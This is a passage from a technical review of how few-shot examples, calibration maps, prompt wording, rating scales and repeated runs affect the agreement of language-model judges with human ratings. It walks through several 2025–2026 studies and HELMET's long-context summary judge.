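Thieffry and Martinc systematically varied the number of examples in their readability experiment. They asked five open models to assign reading levels to texts from three English collections and one Slovene collection. The collections had between three and 13 levels, and the main prompt defined each level. The models rated texts written for learners and other readers rather than model output, so the study shows how examples help a judge use a scale but doesn't directly test how well it grades answers.

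Across the models and collections, the average Spearman correlation with the assigned levels was 0.603 with no examples. It rose to 0.646 with one example per level, then fell to 0.640 with two and 0.634 with three. The average combines opposite trends. On WeeBit, a collection of short articles for different age groups, the correlation rose at every step, from 0.553 to 0.642. On Newsela, which contains news articles rewritten for different school grades, it fell at every step, from 0.797 to 0.751.

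Yet the share of texts placed on exactly the right level kept rising in all four collections. Qwen3.5-9B shows the difference on the Newsela articles when it answers without reasoning first:

| Examples per level | Spearman's rho | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.679 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 0.704 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.705 | 0.651 |
| 3 | 0.681 | 0.675 |

Weighted kappa nearly doubled, while the ranking of the articles barely improved. Without examples, the model already ranked the articles fairly well but put them at the wrong levels. This is a milder form of judge P's error in the six-answer example, where every score was one point too high. Examples are well suited to correcting it because the boundary between grades 5 and 6 is a convention that a reader could not work out from the text alone. As with judge P, the correction matters more for applying a pass mark than for comparing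 two models.

Small differences between the correlations may be noise. When Thieffry and Martinc ran their best setup twice on the same 567 texts, with different hardware and context lengths, the correlation changed by 0.049 without examples and by 0.122 with one example per level. The average gain from the first example was only 0.043. That figure is steadier than any single run because it averages over many models and collections, but a developer who tested one judge on one collection could easily mistake noise for an effect.

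### Correcting the scores afterwards

If examples mainly teach a judge how to use the scale, a simpler option is to let it score in its own way and correct the scores afterwards. Van den Burg and colleagues corrected them with a linear map fitted to human labels. They usually fitted the map on 100 labelled items per task and tested it on 300 others.

The calculation starts with two tables of zeros and ones. In Z, each row is an answer, and a 1 marks the label that the judge gave it. Y does the same for the human labels. The map W is the matrix that makes ZW as close as possible to Y:

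minimise ‖ZW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps the calculation stable, and the researchers set λ to just 0.000001. The solution is:

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY

This is less complicated than it looks. Because every row of Z contains a single 1, ZᵀZ simply counts how often the judge used each label, and ZᵀY counts how often each judge label occurred with each human label. An entry of W is therefore:

W_ab = n_ab / (n_a + λ)

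Here n_a is the number of answers the judge labelled a, and n_ab is the number of those that people labelled b. W_ab is effectively the share of the judge's a's that people labelled b. The method then replaces each a with the human label that has the largest share, so the map works as a lookup table.

A table like this can fully correct judge P's scores. It changes 2s to 1s, 3s to 2s, and so on, which raises agreement from none of the six answers to all six. It can also correct a reversed scale, as long as the judge reverses it consistently.

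However, no table of replacement scores can give judge Q more than the four matches it already had. Q gave a 4 to three answers that people had scored 2, 4 and 4. Any replacement for that 4 applies to all three answers, so the table cannot put the weak answer below the two good ones. In general, the table changes the score for a whole group of answers, so it cannot move a misplaced answer from one group to another.

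On the real tasks, the map did much more for accuracy than the examples did. These are the results for Claude 3 Sonnet, with simple averages over the 29 tasks in the last row:

| Task | Zero-shot | With examples | Zero-shot, then map | With examples, then map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of news summaries | 4.5% | 35.6% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| Factual consistency of news summaries | 83.6% | 75.0% | 85.4% | 87.1% |
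| Type of medical reply | 5.6% | 8.6% | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| Translation quality | 19.5% | 15.3% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Average of all 29 tasks | 52.1% | 52.9% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

The map helped most on the medical task. A professional nurse had labelled many replies "not medical", while the judges tended to label the same replies "non-serious". Showing the judges one example per label hardly changed this, but the map could translate one label into the other.

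van den Burg and colleagues report an average improvement of 142% across the three judges, which makes the method sound more powerful than it is. That figure averages relative changes, so a task that starts near zero can dominate it. For Claude the average was 117%, and almost nine-tenths of that came from summary fluency and the type of medical reply. Claude's average gain was 10.4 percentage points over all the tasks, and 5.6 points without those two.

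The comparison also favours the map because it usually used far more human labels than the prompt did. On the medical task, though, one or two labelled items per category were enough for a large improvement, so the number of labels does not fully explain the result there.

A more serious problem is that the map can raise accuracy by discarding information. Suppose people give most summaries a 5, including 60% of those the judge scores 3 and 95% of those it scores 5. The judge's scores clearly carry information about quality, but the lookup table turns both the 3s and the 5s into 5s because 5 is the most common human score in each group.

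Something like this may have happened on summary fluency. The three judges had accuracies of 4.5%, 3.3% and 2.6% before the correction, and 79.7%, 79.7% and 80.2% after it. The accuracies after correction are so close most likely because the maps mostly return the most common human label. Kappa would show whether they do, but accuracy alone cannot. To compare models, a developer could instead replace each judge label with the average human score for that label, which would keep the 3s below the 5s in the invented example.

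Maps sometimes transfer to new material. A map fitted to coherence ratings for one set of reasoning answers improved all three judges on three other sets. But the test covered only one criterion and GPT-3 wrote all the answers, so it gives little evidence about whether a map transfers to another model's answers. A judge's leniency can also depend on who wrote the answer, as in the German legal study, so a map fitted to people's answers may not work for language models' answers.

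For long documents, the map does have the practical advantage of adding nothing to the prompt, though people still have to score the sample.

### A good validation score on older stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* shows how much can change between validating a judge and using it. The study started with 97 stories that five people had rated for authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. It drew a varied set of examples from 20% of the stories and tested the judges on the other 80%.

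The average Spearman correlation between Llama 3.1 70B's ratings and the human ratings was 0.573 with five examples, 0.606 with seven and 0.578 with ten. The test had fewer than 80 stories, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The best number of examples also depended on the quality being rated. Going from five to ten examples raised the correlation for empathy from 0.596 to 0.671 but lowered it for engagement from 0.450 to 0.387.

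The researchers did not run the same judges without examples, so these figures do not show what the examples contributed. Their nearest comparison, a zero-shot GPT-4o judge from an earlier study, reached about 0.51, but it also differed from their judges in other ways.

The researchers then combined the best setup for each quality into an ensemble, which reached 0.644. They acknowledge that this figure is probably too high, since they chose the setups and tested the ensemble on the same stories.

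Next they used the ensemble on 60 new pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason before answering (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1), and the other came from a model without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven students cast 55.2% of their votes for the reasoning model's story, while the ensemble preferred it in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%). In the DeepSeek pairs, the reasoning model got 42.9% of the students' votes, but the ensemble chose it 95% of the time.

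The students were a weak standard for assessing the judge. Any two of them agreed on which story was better overall only 51.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But their disagreement with each other doesn't fully explain the judge's disagreement with them. All seven students agreed on just three pairs, and the judge chose the reasoning model's story in all three, even though the students unanimously preferred DeepSeek-V3's story in one of them.

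All five setups in the ensemble used examples and shared this tilt, so the experiment cannot show whether a zero-shot judge would have done better. The examples might have contributed to the problem. They came from a collection that included many weaker models' stories, and a judge that learns the scale from weak stories may give nearly everything from a newer model a score close to 5. In one pair that the researchers describe in detail, the judge gave GPT-5's story the full 5.00 on four of the five qualities and GPT-4o's between 4.00 and 4.90, but most of the students preferred GPT-4o's story.

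The judge's scores also varied somewhat with style. Across the 120 stories, those with shorter sentences tended to score higher, and sentence length had a correlation of −0.70 with the engagement score. This cannot fully explain the scores, because the DeepSeek stories differed little in sentence length.

### Why the results differ

Examples helped most when the judge had misunderstood the labels. Written definitions can provide some of the same benefit. When Thieffry and Martinc removed the definitions of the reading levels from the prompt, the average correlation dropped by between 0.013 and 0.133, depending on the model. Adding the first example per level raised the correlation by 0.080 for models that answered directly. A developer with a vague rubric might therefore gain as much from improving the rubric as from adding examples, and a better rubric usually takes up less of the prompt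 than examples do.

Including a reference answer can improve a judge's accuracy far more than adding examples. In Badshah and Sajjad's factual test, removing the correct answer from the prompt cut GPT-3.5's macro-F1 on one set of questions from 0.951 to 0.478. The human raters also agreed almost perfectly with one another, so there were few borderline cases for examples to clarify, whereas long summaries are likely to produce many more. The 2% gain from examples could therefore underestimate how much they would help with long summaries, though the experiment gives no reason to expect a larger gain.

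Reasoning seems to replace some of the benefit of examples. In the readability study, the first example per level improved the correlation by 0.080 for models that answered directly but by only 0.016 for those trained to reason before answering. The best setup, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, averaged 0.771 over the four collections without examples and 0.772 with one per level. Reasoning replaced less of the benefit for exact labels, measured by weighted kappa, where direct answering gained only about 1.3 times as much from the first example as trained reasoning did. Reasoning apparently helped the models order the texts, but they still benefited from seeing how people had used the scale.

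Asking for reasoning did not have the same effect. When the researchers told models without such training to write an analysis before giving a level, the first example still added 0.063 to the correlation.

Prompt length is another likely cause, but it is hard to isolate. Newsela has 11 levels and a median text of about 4,300 characters, so three examples per level add roughly 140,000 characters. OneStopEnglish, with equally long texts but only three levels, needs about 39,000. The longest prompts did not always fit, and for 25.2% of the Newsela texts, at least one prompt was missing part of the text the model was supposed to grade. The drop in correlation on Newsela may therefore reflect missing text as much as any difficulty with long prompts. The size of the drop also varied by model. With direct answers, phi-4's correlation fell from 0.841 to 0.608, while Gemma 3's fell only from 0.810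 to 0.787.

van den Burg and colleagues suggest length as a possible reason for their weak results too. Some of their prompts may have become too long for the judge to follow the instructions well, or may have approached the limit of what it could read. Their judges came out in 2023 and 2024, and newer models can read much longer prompts, so this particular obstacle has probably shrunk.

Most of the other judges are old as well. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude v1 are from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are from 2024. The two studies from autumn 2026 included newer judges, but these were open models, and the readability study used only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. None of the six studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The readability results suggest that a first example would help strong reasoning models only a little with ranking and somewhat more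 with matching human labels, but this extrapolates from small models grading short texts.

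## How examples, wording and scale move the scores

Comparisons of zero-shot and few-shot judging often use only one set of examples, and another set might have given a different result. Swapping one set for another can change the scores more than adding examples to a zero-shot prompt.

### Three acceptances and one rejection

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether a judge becomes more generous when most of its examples show accepted answers. A video model first answered questions about short clips from two collections. In NExT-QA the reference answers are often phrases, and in MSVD-QA nearly all are single words. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, then accepted or rejected each answer by comparing it with the reference, without seeing the videos.

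The judge's prompt contained four examples with verdicts, and the researchers tested four sets of these examples. One set had one acceptance and three rejections, two had two of each, and one had three acceptances and one rejection. The judge assessed the same 200 answers from each collection with every set, so only the examples changed. Two annotators labelled those answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed on 85% of them for NExT-QA and 86% for MSVD-QA. For the rest, about one answer in seven, a language model (Claude Opus 4.7) chose between the two human labels.

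| Collection | Examples (accepting : rejecting) | Judge accepts | False accepts | False rejects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA (humans accept 56.5%) | 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.357 |
| | 2 : 2, set A | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.168 |
| | 2 : 2, set B | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.301 |
| | 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.195 |
| MSVD-QA (humans accept 63.5%) | 1 : 3 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 0.340 |
| | 2 : 2, set A | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.211 |
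| | 2 : 2, set B | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 0.354 |
| | 3 : 1 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 0.209 |

With three examples of accepted answers, the judge accepted 86.0% of the NExT-QA answers, almost 30 points more than the humans did. It rejected only 21 of the 87 answers the humans had rejected. But with three examples of rejected answers, its acceptance rate was within two points of the human rate in both collections.

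Balanced examples removed the leniency, but they did not necessarily make the judge any better at telling good answers from bad. The counts for NExT-QA show why. With the accepting set, the judge agreed with the humans on 127 of 200 answers, so p_o is 0.635. The judge accepted 86.0% and the humans 56.5%, which gives:

p_e = 0.860 × 0.565 + 0.140 × 0.435 = 0.547

kappa = (0.635 − 0.547) / (1 − 0.547) = 0.195

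With balanced set A, the judge agreed on only 118 of 200 answers. Observed agreement (p_o) is 0.590, agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.507, and kappa is 0.168, slightly lower than with the skewed set. The acceptance rate looks right because the 40 false accepts and 42 false rejects almost cancel out.

This affects comparisons between models. Suppose people would accept 70% of one model's answers and 50% of another's, and the judge makes errors at the same rates as on NExT-QA. The judge would accept 88% and 85% with the skewed set, and 58% and 54% with balanced set A. Both sets shrink the 20-point gap to about four points or less, although only the skewed set makes the judge look lenient.

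Balanced set B gave a higher kappa than balanced set A on both collections, which suggests that the content of the examples matters as well as their labels. But each kappa has a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference on either collection could be chance. The comparison with human labels included no zero-shot judge, so it cannot show whether any of the four sets was better than no examples.

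### Why the effect might run in one direction

Ahmad and colleagues explain the asymmetry as a combination of two known tendencies. Language models lean towards whichever label is most common in their examples, as researchers found with GPT-3 in 2021, and judges tend to be lenient. This judge accepts an answer when it gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No", so its rule has this form:

accept if m + b > 0

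Here m is the judge's margin in favour of "Yes" for a particular answer, and b is how much the examples shift that margin. A positive b turns narrow rejections into acceptances. A negative b should do the reverse, but on this account it changes little because it first has to overcome the judge's existing lean towards "Yes".

The results only partly fit this explanation. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the humans did, so it had no visible bias for other examples to overcome. Examples that push equally hard toward "Yes" and "No" could still have unequal effects if the judge was close to changing its answer on many of its rejections but few of its acceptances. Checking this would require the judge's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for each answer, which the researchers did not record.

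The evidence for the asymmetry itself is also thin, because each skew was tested with only one set of examples. The accepting set contained more questions about the order of events and fewer about causes than the others. Ahmad and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain such a large jump, because acceptance rates differed by only about nine points between question types. That seems reasonable, but with only one set per skew, the four particular examples or their order may still have affected the result.

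Runs with a single example offer some evidence that the example's verdict affects how often the judge accepts answers. Accepting examples led to acceptance rates on average 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA than rejecting ones. But each average covers just two examples, and on NExT-QA one of the rejecting examples led to a slightly higher rate than one of the accepting ones.

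The judge was also small, and the answers were short. Humans accepted somewhat more than half of the answers, so a balanced set came fairly close to the true mix. In FABLES, where about 90% of the claims were faithful, a balanced set would be much further from the true mix and might make a judge too strict.

### The luck of a single draw

The same study shows that results from a single example can be misleading. On the full NExT-QA test, the acceptance rate ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% depending on which of five examples was used, compared with 55.1% for a zero-shot prompt. A researcher who tried only the first example would have reported a rise of 16.1 points. The average rise over all five was 5.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

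In these runs, the video model also saw the examples, and they affected how it phrased its answers. The 18-point range therefore reflects changes in both the answers and the judging. With four examples per prompt, the range was only 4.2 points, excluding the set with three acceptances. Larger sets probably vary less because the peculiarities of individual examples partly average out.

### Covering the whole scale

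On a scale with more than two scores, a balanced set of examples needs to show what poor, middling and good answers look like. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) tested this in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, using interviews for university healthcare courses. Human assessors had scored 1,001 spoken responses to four questions, rating qualities such as empathy from 1 to 7. The judge, Llama 3.1 405B, received transcripts averaging about 450 words and tended to score them too high.

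For a question about consoling a grieving friend, the researchers compared 24 prompts. They took low, medium and high examples from the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the human scores. These are some of the results:

| Examples | Quadratic weighted kappa | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 1.44 |
| 1 low | 0.278 | 1.25 |
| 1 high | 0.257 | 1.22 |
| 3 low | 0.329 | 1.18 |
| 3 high | 0.280 | 1.27 |
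| 1 low, 1 medium, 1 high | 0.363 | 1.17 |
| 4 low | 0.274 | 1.23 |
| 4 high | 0.212 | 1.45 |
| 2 low, 1 medium, 1 high | 0.329 | 1.16 |

One example from each level gave the highest weighted kappa. For any given number of examples, using only low ones gave a higher kappa than using only high ones. This makes sense for a judge that starts out too generous, and it resembles the result on NExT-QA, where accepting examples made the judge worse.

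Huynh and colleagues reported that with four or more examples, the scores became heavily biased towards the score of the last example, and concluded that three was the practical limit. The table supports a weaker conclusion, since three of the four sets with four examples repeated a single level. The mixed set of four reached a kappa of 0.329, higher than six of the ten sets with three examples, and had the lowest squared error of all 24 prompts. A direct test of order would change only which example came last.

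The 0.363 figure is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of 24 results on one question. But picking the best result cannot explain the whole gain, because all but one of the 23 prompts with examples beat the zero-shot prompt, and the researchers later found a similar benefit on two sets of school essays.

Examples chosen for their similarity to the answer being scored worked less well than the fixed set of low, medium and high examples. When Huynh and colleagues had a program find the three most similar transcripts, weighted kappa reached only 0.292. Because 85% of the assessors' scores were 4, 5 or 6, similar transcripts usually had similar scores and covered little of the scale. Replacing just one of the fixed examples with a similar transcript gave a kappa of 0.329, which was better than using three similar transcripts but still below the fixed set.

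The researchers got a larger improvement by giving each quality its own prompt instead of requesting all nine scores in one, choosing three examples for each quality, and removing filler from the transcripts. Weighted kappa rose from 0.363 to 0.533. Because they made these changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed. The human scores were also an imperfect standard for a judge that reads transcripts, since the assessors had watched the videos.

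### One scored example or eight runs

When documents are long, a developer may have room for only one example. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested the use of one example on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each question has four answers, one marked as best. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10, and a result counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three.

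The prompt included one earlier question with an answer and its score. One version included two such examples, one good and one bad.

| Example in the prompt | Correct with one run | Correct with the mean of eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad answer | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer from another category of question | 72.4% | 81.7% |

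In a single run, the examples added between 0.7 and 2.1 points. Averaging eight runs without the examples added almost ten points, and adding the examples then gave no further gain. Much of the gain from averaging came from breaking ties, which count as errors on this measure. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions with one run to 4.5% with eight.

The example from another category helped as much as a good answer from the same category. Lail and Markham take this as a sign that examples give the judge a general anchor for its scale rather than knowledge about a type of question. Such an anchor helps little in a test that depends only on which of the four answers scores highest.

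GPT-5.4 had also produced the score in the example, so the prompt contained no information about how people use the scale. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about human-scored examples or about uses that depend on absolute scores. The questions and answers were also short, averaging about 576 tokens.

Adding one sentence about what to look for raised accuracy more than the scored example did, by 3.0 points in a single run and by 2.1 points over eight runs. For factual questions, the sentence told the judge to check for false claims and unsupported statements.

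### Running the same prompt again

Averaging helps because judges often give the same answer different scores when rerun. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025, *Rating Roulette*) measured this by running three open models three times each, with identical prompts and the models' usual random sampling. One of their tests, SummaC, combines six datasets of summaries that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source. The task is similar to judging faithfulness to long documents, though the sources are much shorter.

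| Judge | Agreement between its own runs (alpha) | The same with ten examples | Balanced accuracy | The same with ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.325 | 61.4% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.628 | 0.617 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.780 | 80.6% | 80.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. The figures in the table use the majority verdict from three runs. Adding ten examples, five of each label, made no judge steadier and improved accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The largest gain was for Llama, whose single-run accuracy had a standard deviation of about two points.

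Song and colleagues did get steadier scores, but they used far more examples, along with reasons written by the judge itself. Ten balanced examples did not reduce accuracy here, but one example per label did in the factual-consistency test by van den Burg and colleagues.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned off random sampling, which should make repeated runs identical. Accuracy was then 58.4% for Llama, 69.3% for DeepSeek and 79.2% for Qwen, which is close to the average accuracy of a single run but below that of a majority vote over three runs.

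### Asking in other words

Rewording the question can change the verdict, even with almost no random sampling. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models the original version of each prompt and four rewordings. For example, one prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", and a rewording asked whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. Human reviewers rated the prompts' equivalence at an average of 76 out of 100, so most were close in meaning but perhaps not identical.

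Five runs of an unchanged prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. (Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels.) Across the five wordings, the average kappa was 0.40 in the study's breakdown by task and 0.24 in its main text. Ten freelancers given the same variety of wordings reached 0.80.

The effect of wording depended heavily on the task. Average kappa was only 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue, but 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence. The second task is closer to checking faithfulness, so faithfulness scores may be less sensitive to wording than general quality scores. Kappa on that task still varied by model, from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi K2.5.

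The rewordings hardly affected how well the scores correlated with human ratings. On three datasets, the best wording raised the correlation by at most 0.02 over the original. The scores can change without much effect on the correlation, because different wordings can produce different errors of about the same size. A uniform change in leniency would not affect the correlation either.

Averaging the scores from all five wordings gave correlations of 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. Subasic and colleagues recommend a stricter rule that accepts a score only if more than half of the wordings produce it. This reached 0.55 to 0.63, but it leaves out answers with no majority score, which are probably harder to judge. When the researchers included those answers using their average scores, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.61, and simple averaging did better on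 two of the three datasets.

In some cases, rewording the prompt also changed which model ranked first. The researchers ranked four models under all five wordings, using one judge and 100 answers per task. On short factual questions, the average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.18, and three of the four rewordings changed the winner, but on one set of everyday dialogues the ranking never changed. Some of these reversals may involve near-ties, because models of similar quality can easily swap places with only 100 answers.

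A few-shot prompt differs in wording from a zero-shot one, so if a researcher tests one of each, a small difference in agreement could come from the scored examples or from the change in wording alone.

### Brief and detailed instructions

A longer rubric is another possible alternative to examples. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues compared three levels of instruction on eight human-rated datasets. The shortest prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5, the next named a criterion such as coherence, and the longest defined the criterion and explained each score. The table gives average Pearson correlations with the human ratings for models from 2023 and 2024.

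| Judge | General quality | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion brought nearly all of the improvement. Full rubrics helped more with reasoning tasks and with unusual criteria, such as how engaging a story was. They did not always help with judging whether a reply used the supplied facts, where GPT-4 Turbo's correlation fell from 0.365 with the name alone to 0.318 with the full rubric.

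Some of the judges' success did not depend on their instructions. Murugadoss and colleagues also scored texts without a judging prompt, using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. A judge can therefore agree with people on fluency largely because both give higher scores to text that the model is likely to produce.

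Detailed rubrics can still be useful. If a rubric corrected a judge's leniency, Pearson's r would not reflect the improvement. Huynh and colleagues used weighted kappa instead and found a larger effect on school essays. Replacing the detailed rubric with a generic one lowered kappa from 0.638 to 0.561 on one set and from 0.663 to 0.543 on the other. Removing the three examples instead lowered it to 0.508 and 0.503, so on these essays the examples contributed more than the details of the rubric.

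### A scale from 0 to 5, 10 or 100

The numbers on the scale can also affect agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. Every scale allowed fractions, so raters could make fine distinctions even on the 0–5 scale. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' mean score and the models' mean score.

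| Material | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Answers to questions that invite false beliefs | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers from MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

Li and colleagues recommend 0–5 as the best scale on average, but its advantage over 0–100 is small and depends on the task. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, and 0–100 did best on sentence similarity. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so chance could easily change how the scales rank on any one of them. The figures for all 150 items are also high partly because the mix of tasks gives a wider range of scores than any single task does.

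The weak result for 0–10 may be partly due to the human raters. Among the six men, the intraclass correlation fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while among the six women it stayed at about 0.93. Because people and models changed scales together, the experiment does not show which scale a judge should use to match existing human scores.

Random variation also complicates the comparison. Li and colleagues repeated the test for two models at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the students on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, with no steady trend. That difference of 0.08 is larger than the 0.048 gap between the best and worst scales averaged across all six models, although averaging makes those figures steadier.

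### Testing a set of examples

A fair test of few-shot judging needs several draws of examples. Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over at least four, alongside a matching zero-shot baseline. If the results from different draws have a standard deviation of s, the uncertainty in their mean is approximately:

standard error = s / √(number of draws)

For the single examples on NExT-QA, s was 6.8 points, so reducing the standard error to one point would take about 46 draws. For sets of four without the accepting skew, s was 2.0 points, so four draws would be enough. These figures include the effect of the examples on the video model, so they are only a rough guide to how many draws a judge would need.

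Each set of examples should balance the labels or cover the whole scale, and the last example should not have the same score in every set. If one label is rare in the real material, a second mix that reflects this is worth testing. A developer can then check how lenient the judge is and how many of the rare errors it catches.

The zero-shot judge should have a named criterion, a clear rubric and as many runs or rewordings as the few-shot judge. This matters especially for long documents, because three examples that each include a full source use about as many input tokens as three extra zero-shot runs, and the extra runs might improve agreement more.

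Evaluators need to divide human ratings into three separate groups, one to supply the examples, one to choose between prompts and one to measure the final result, or the winning prompt will look better than it is. This may have happened with the best of the 24 interview prompts. With long documents, all answers about one book or case file should stay in the same group. Otherwise, a judge could learn facts about a novel from an example and use them to score another summary of it.

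The last group also has to be large enough. Suppose the researchers count how often each judge matches the human label. When the two judges are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference between them is approximately:

standard error = √(d / n)

Suppose a judge prompted with examples and one prompted without them label the same answers, and exactly one of the two matches the human label on 20% of them. With 200 answers, the difference between the judges' rates of agreement with humans has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, which is too large to detect a two-point gain from examples. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,000 answers, and more if many of them concern the same few documents.

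## Human checks reported by long-context benchmarks

HELMET, the long-context benchmark by Yen and colleagues, scores summaries with a few-shot judge. The human check of that judge covered 20 summaries, far fewer than the 2,000 answers a developer might need to detect a small gain from examples. HELMET is still worth studying because Yen and colleagues published the judge's prompts, the scoring formula and an account of the check. Its ranking of 59 models is now mostly of historical interest, since the strongest were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

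### From a reference summary to a score

HELMET has two summarisation tasks. In one, models summarise novels with a median length of about 154,000 tokens. In the other, they summarise the documents from civil rights lawsuits, with a median of about 90,000. Each novel or lawsuit comes with a reference summary. The judge, GPT-4o, never reads the novel or the court documents. It works from the reference in four steps:

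1. It splits the reference into key points, each of which makes a single claim.
2. It counts the key points that appear in the model's summary. Dividing by the number of key points gives recall.
3. It counts the sentences in the model's summary that the reference supports. Dividing by the number of sentences gives precision.
4. It gives the summary a 1 for fluency, or a 0 if the text is incoherent or repetitive.

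The final score is the F1 of precision and recall, multiplied by fluency.

If a summary contains five of the reference's eight key points, its recall is 0.625. If the reference supports six of the summary's ten sentences, its precision is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.61. The final score is this F1 if GPT-4o rates the summary as fluent, and zero otherwise.

The fluency rule is drastic, but it catches failures that word matching misses. One Mistral model wrote one sentence about the study of grammar and repeated it hundreds of times. This output scored 12.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, not far below GPT-4o's average of 17.0 on the novels, but the judge gave it zero.

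For the lawsuits, the key points come from a short reference summary. The judge checks the model's sentences against a longer one, so a true sentence is less likely to lack support.

### What the scored examples teach

The recall and precision prompts each contain two handwritten examples with a score and the reasoning behind it. One example concerns a lawsuit against the curfews that Los Angeles and San Bernardino imposed during protests in 2020. The reference has seven key points, and the example counts four of them as present. These are three of its verdicts:

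| Key point | Matching content in the summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The curfews violated free speech, free assembly, free movement and due process | Speech, assembly and movement, but not due process | Present |
| The plaintiffs dropped the case on July 7, 2020 | They dropped it in July 2020 | Present |
| The San Bernardino curfew violated the Establishment Clause | None | Missing |

A judge following the example would therefore accept a key point even when a detail is missing. A stricter reader might reject the first two, leaving only two of the seven key points accepted. In the example for precision, which uses the same summary, three of its four sentences are accepted. With that precision, F1 would be 0.65 under the example's key-point verdicts and 0.41 under the stricter ones.

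When Yen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones, most of the disagreements involved partly supported key points, and GPT-4o was usually more lenient. It tended to overlook a missing name, such as that of a judge or a government department, while people did not. The examples in the prompt may have caused this leniency, or GPT-4o may be lenient without them. Running the same judge without examples would help distinguish these explanations, but Yen and colleagues do not report doing so.

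This kind of leniency can affect a ranking because it helps a model that leaves out names and dates more than one that includes them. In the case with eight key points, accepting one more would raise F1 from 0.61 to 0.67.

HELMET has a nearly zero-shot judge for answers to questions about books and film scripts. Its prompt explains the scores from 0 to 3 and includes only one very short example, in which "They are headed for the North Pole" gets full marks when the reference is "the North Pole". But HELMET reports no figure for agreement with humans on this task, and this judge scores answers rather than summaries, so it cannot stand in for a zero-shot version of the summary judge.

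### Fifty decisions per task

For the human check, Yen and colleagues took ten summaries from each task, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and checked five key points in each. They checked precision in a similar way. The raters were apparently the researchers. They only had to judge whether one short text supported another, so they did not need to read the novels. The check therefore took far less work than the one in FABLES, which depended on people who had read the whole book.

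| Material | Kappa for recall | Kappa for precision |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Lawsuits | 0.72 | 0.83 |

These are good figures, but imprecise ones. If the judge and the raters each found about half of the key points present, a kappa of 0.76 corresponds to six disagreements in 50 decisions. Its standard error is then approximately:

standard error = √(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e) = √(0.88 × 0.12 / 50) / 0.5 = 0.09

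The true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.94, and the range should be wider because the 50 decisions come from only ten summaries. Yen and colleagues don't report agreement between human raters, so the judge's kappa has no human baseline.

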